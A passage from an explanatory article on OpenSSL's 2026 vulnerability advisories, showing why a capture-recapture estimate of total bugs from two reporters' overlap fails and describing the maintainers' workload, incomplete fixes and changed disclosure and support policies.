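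The April and June advisories seem to offer suitable numbers for the formula. AISLE reported seven of the vulnerabilities, and Gaynor, at Anthropic, reported eight. The only one they both reported was CVE-2026-28386, a small memory error in one AES mode. The formula gives 7 × 8 / 1 = 56 bugs in total, of which AISLE and Gaynor had found 14.

That estimate has already failed. OpenSSL published 25 vulnerabilities in those two advisories and at least 41 more by early December, for a total of at least 66. Some of the later ones may be in code added after the spring, but the method's requirements were never met anyway.

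The estimate assumes that both searchers could have found every bug, but once OpenSSL fixes a bug, nobody else can find it. Gaynor's earliest report in these advisories is from 10 March, six weeks after the January release, so he couldn't have reported any of AISLE's twelve January bugs. Adding them to AISLE's list would raise the estimate to 19 × 8 / 1 = 152, even though neither the code nor Gaynor's search would have changed. The two lists overlap only because CVE-2026-28386, which AISLE reported on 6 January, was still unfixed in March.

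The method also requires the searches to be independent. If an advisory leads several people to examine CMS decryption, they find the same bugs there, and the extra overlap makes the formula underestimate the total. Easy bugs have the same effect even without publicity, because everyone finds them and nobody finds the hard ones. The credits cannot show how much publicity and easy bugs lower the estimate, or how much fixes raise it.

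Because the overlap is so small, chance also strongly affects the estimate. A second shared bug would have halved it from 56 to 28, and with no shared bugs the formula would have produced no estimate.

A usable estimate would require an experiment in which two teams searched the same version of OpenSSL for the same length of time, without contact, and reported nothing until both had finished. In the meantime, the teams would have to either leave users exposed to serious bugs or tell the maintainers about those bugs in confidence.

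### The work of fixing them

OpenSSL's maintainers don't appear to have said publicly how much work the extra reports cause, but the dates in their advisories give some idea. They handled the year's three High-severity bugs in 44, 43 and 43 days, so they kept up with the most serious reports. Less urgent ones could wait much longer. Buss's report took 130 days to reach a release, and Amazon's took 99.

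Some of the people who reported bugs also helped fix them. Rogers and Gaynor helped write fixes for June's bugs, and three researchers at the Korean university KENTECH submitted a patch with their report. But OpenSSL's developers still had to check each report, rate its severity and adapt the fix to as many as seven branches.

Incomplete fixes also created more work. In September, OpenSSL fixed a QUIC bug that let an attacker use up about 400 MB of memory by never confirming that messages had arrived. The developers had overlooked the case where the attacker sends the same message repeatedly, so they announced another vulnerability, CVE-2026-107494, on 24 November.

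Under its new policy, OpenSSL fixes bugs rated Low in public and announces them weekly, so it has fewer reports to keep secret. *OpenSSLに脆弱性4件 QUICなどでサービス停止のおそれ、修正版は12月1日* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how this worked in November. OpenSSL published three weekly notices covering twelve bugs and put the fixes in its public code straight away, but users who rely on finished versions had to wait until 1 December. That gave attackers three weeks to read the descriptions and fixes for the first five bugs. If OpenSSL later raises a Low bug's rating, it will release a new version as soon as possible.

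OpenSSL rated the March bug Low because it only made a server choose a less preferred method for agreeing on keys. Five days after Mráz announced it, the developer Dimitri Ledkov pointed out on OpenSSL's mailing list that the US vulnerability database had given it a score that security scanners treat as High.

OpenSSL ended free updates for 3.0 in September, 3.4 in October and 3.6 at the start of November, which left only 3.5, 4.0 and the new 4.1 with free support. The developers still fix 3.0, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 for paying customers, so this saves them less work than it might seem. Anyone else who stayed on 3.0 no longer gets fixes from OpenSSL, including the one for September's DTLS bug.
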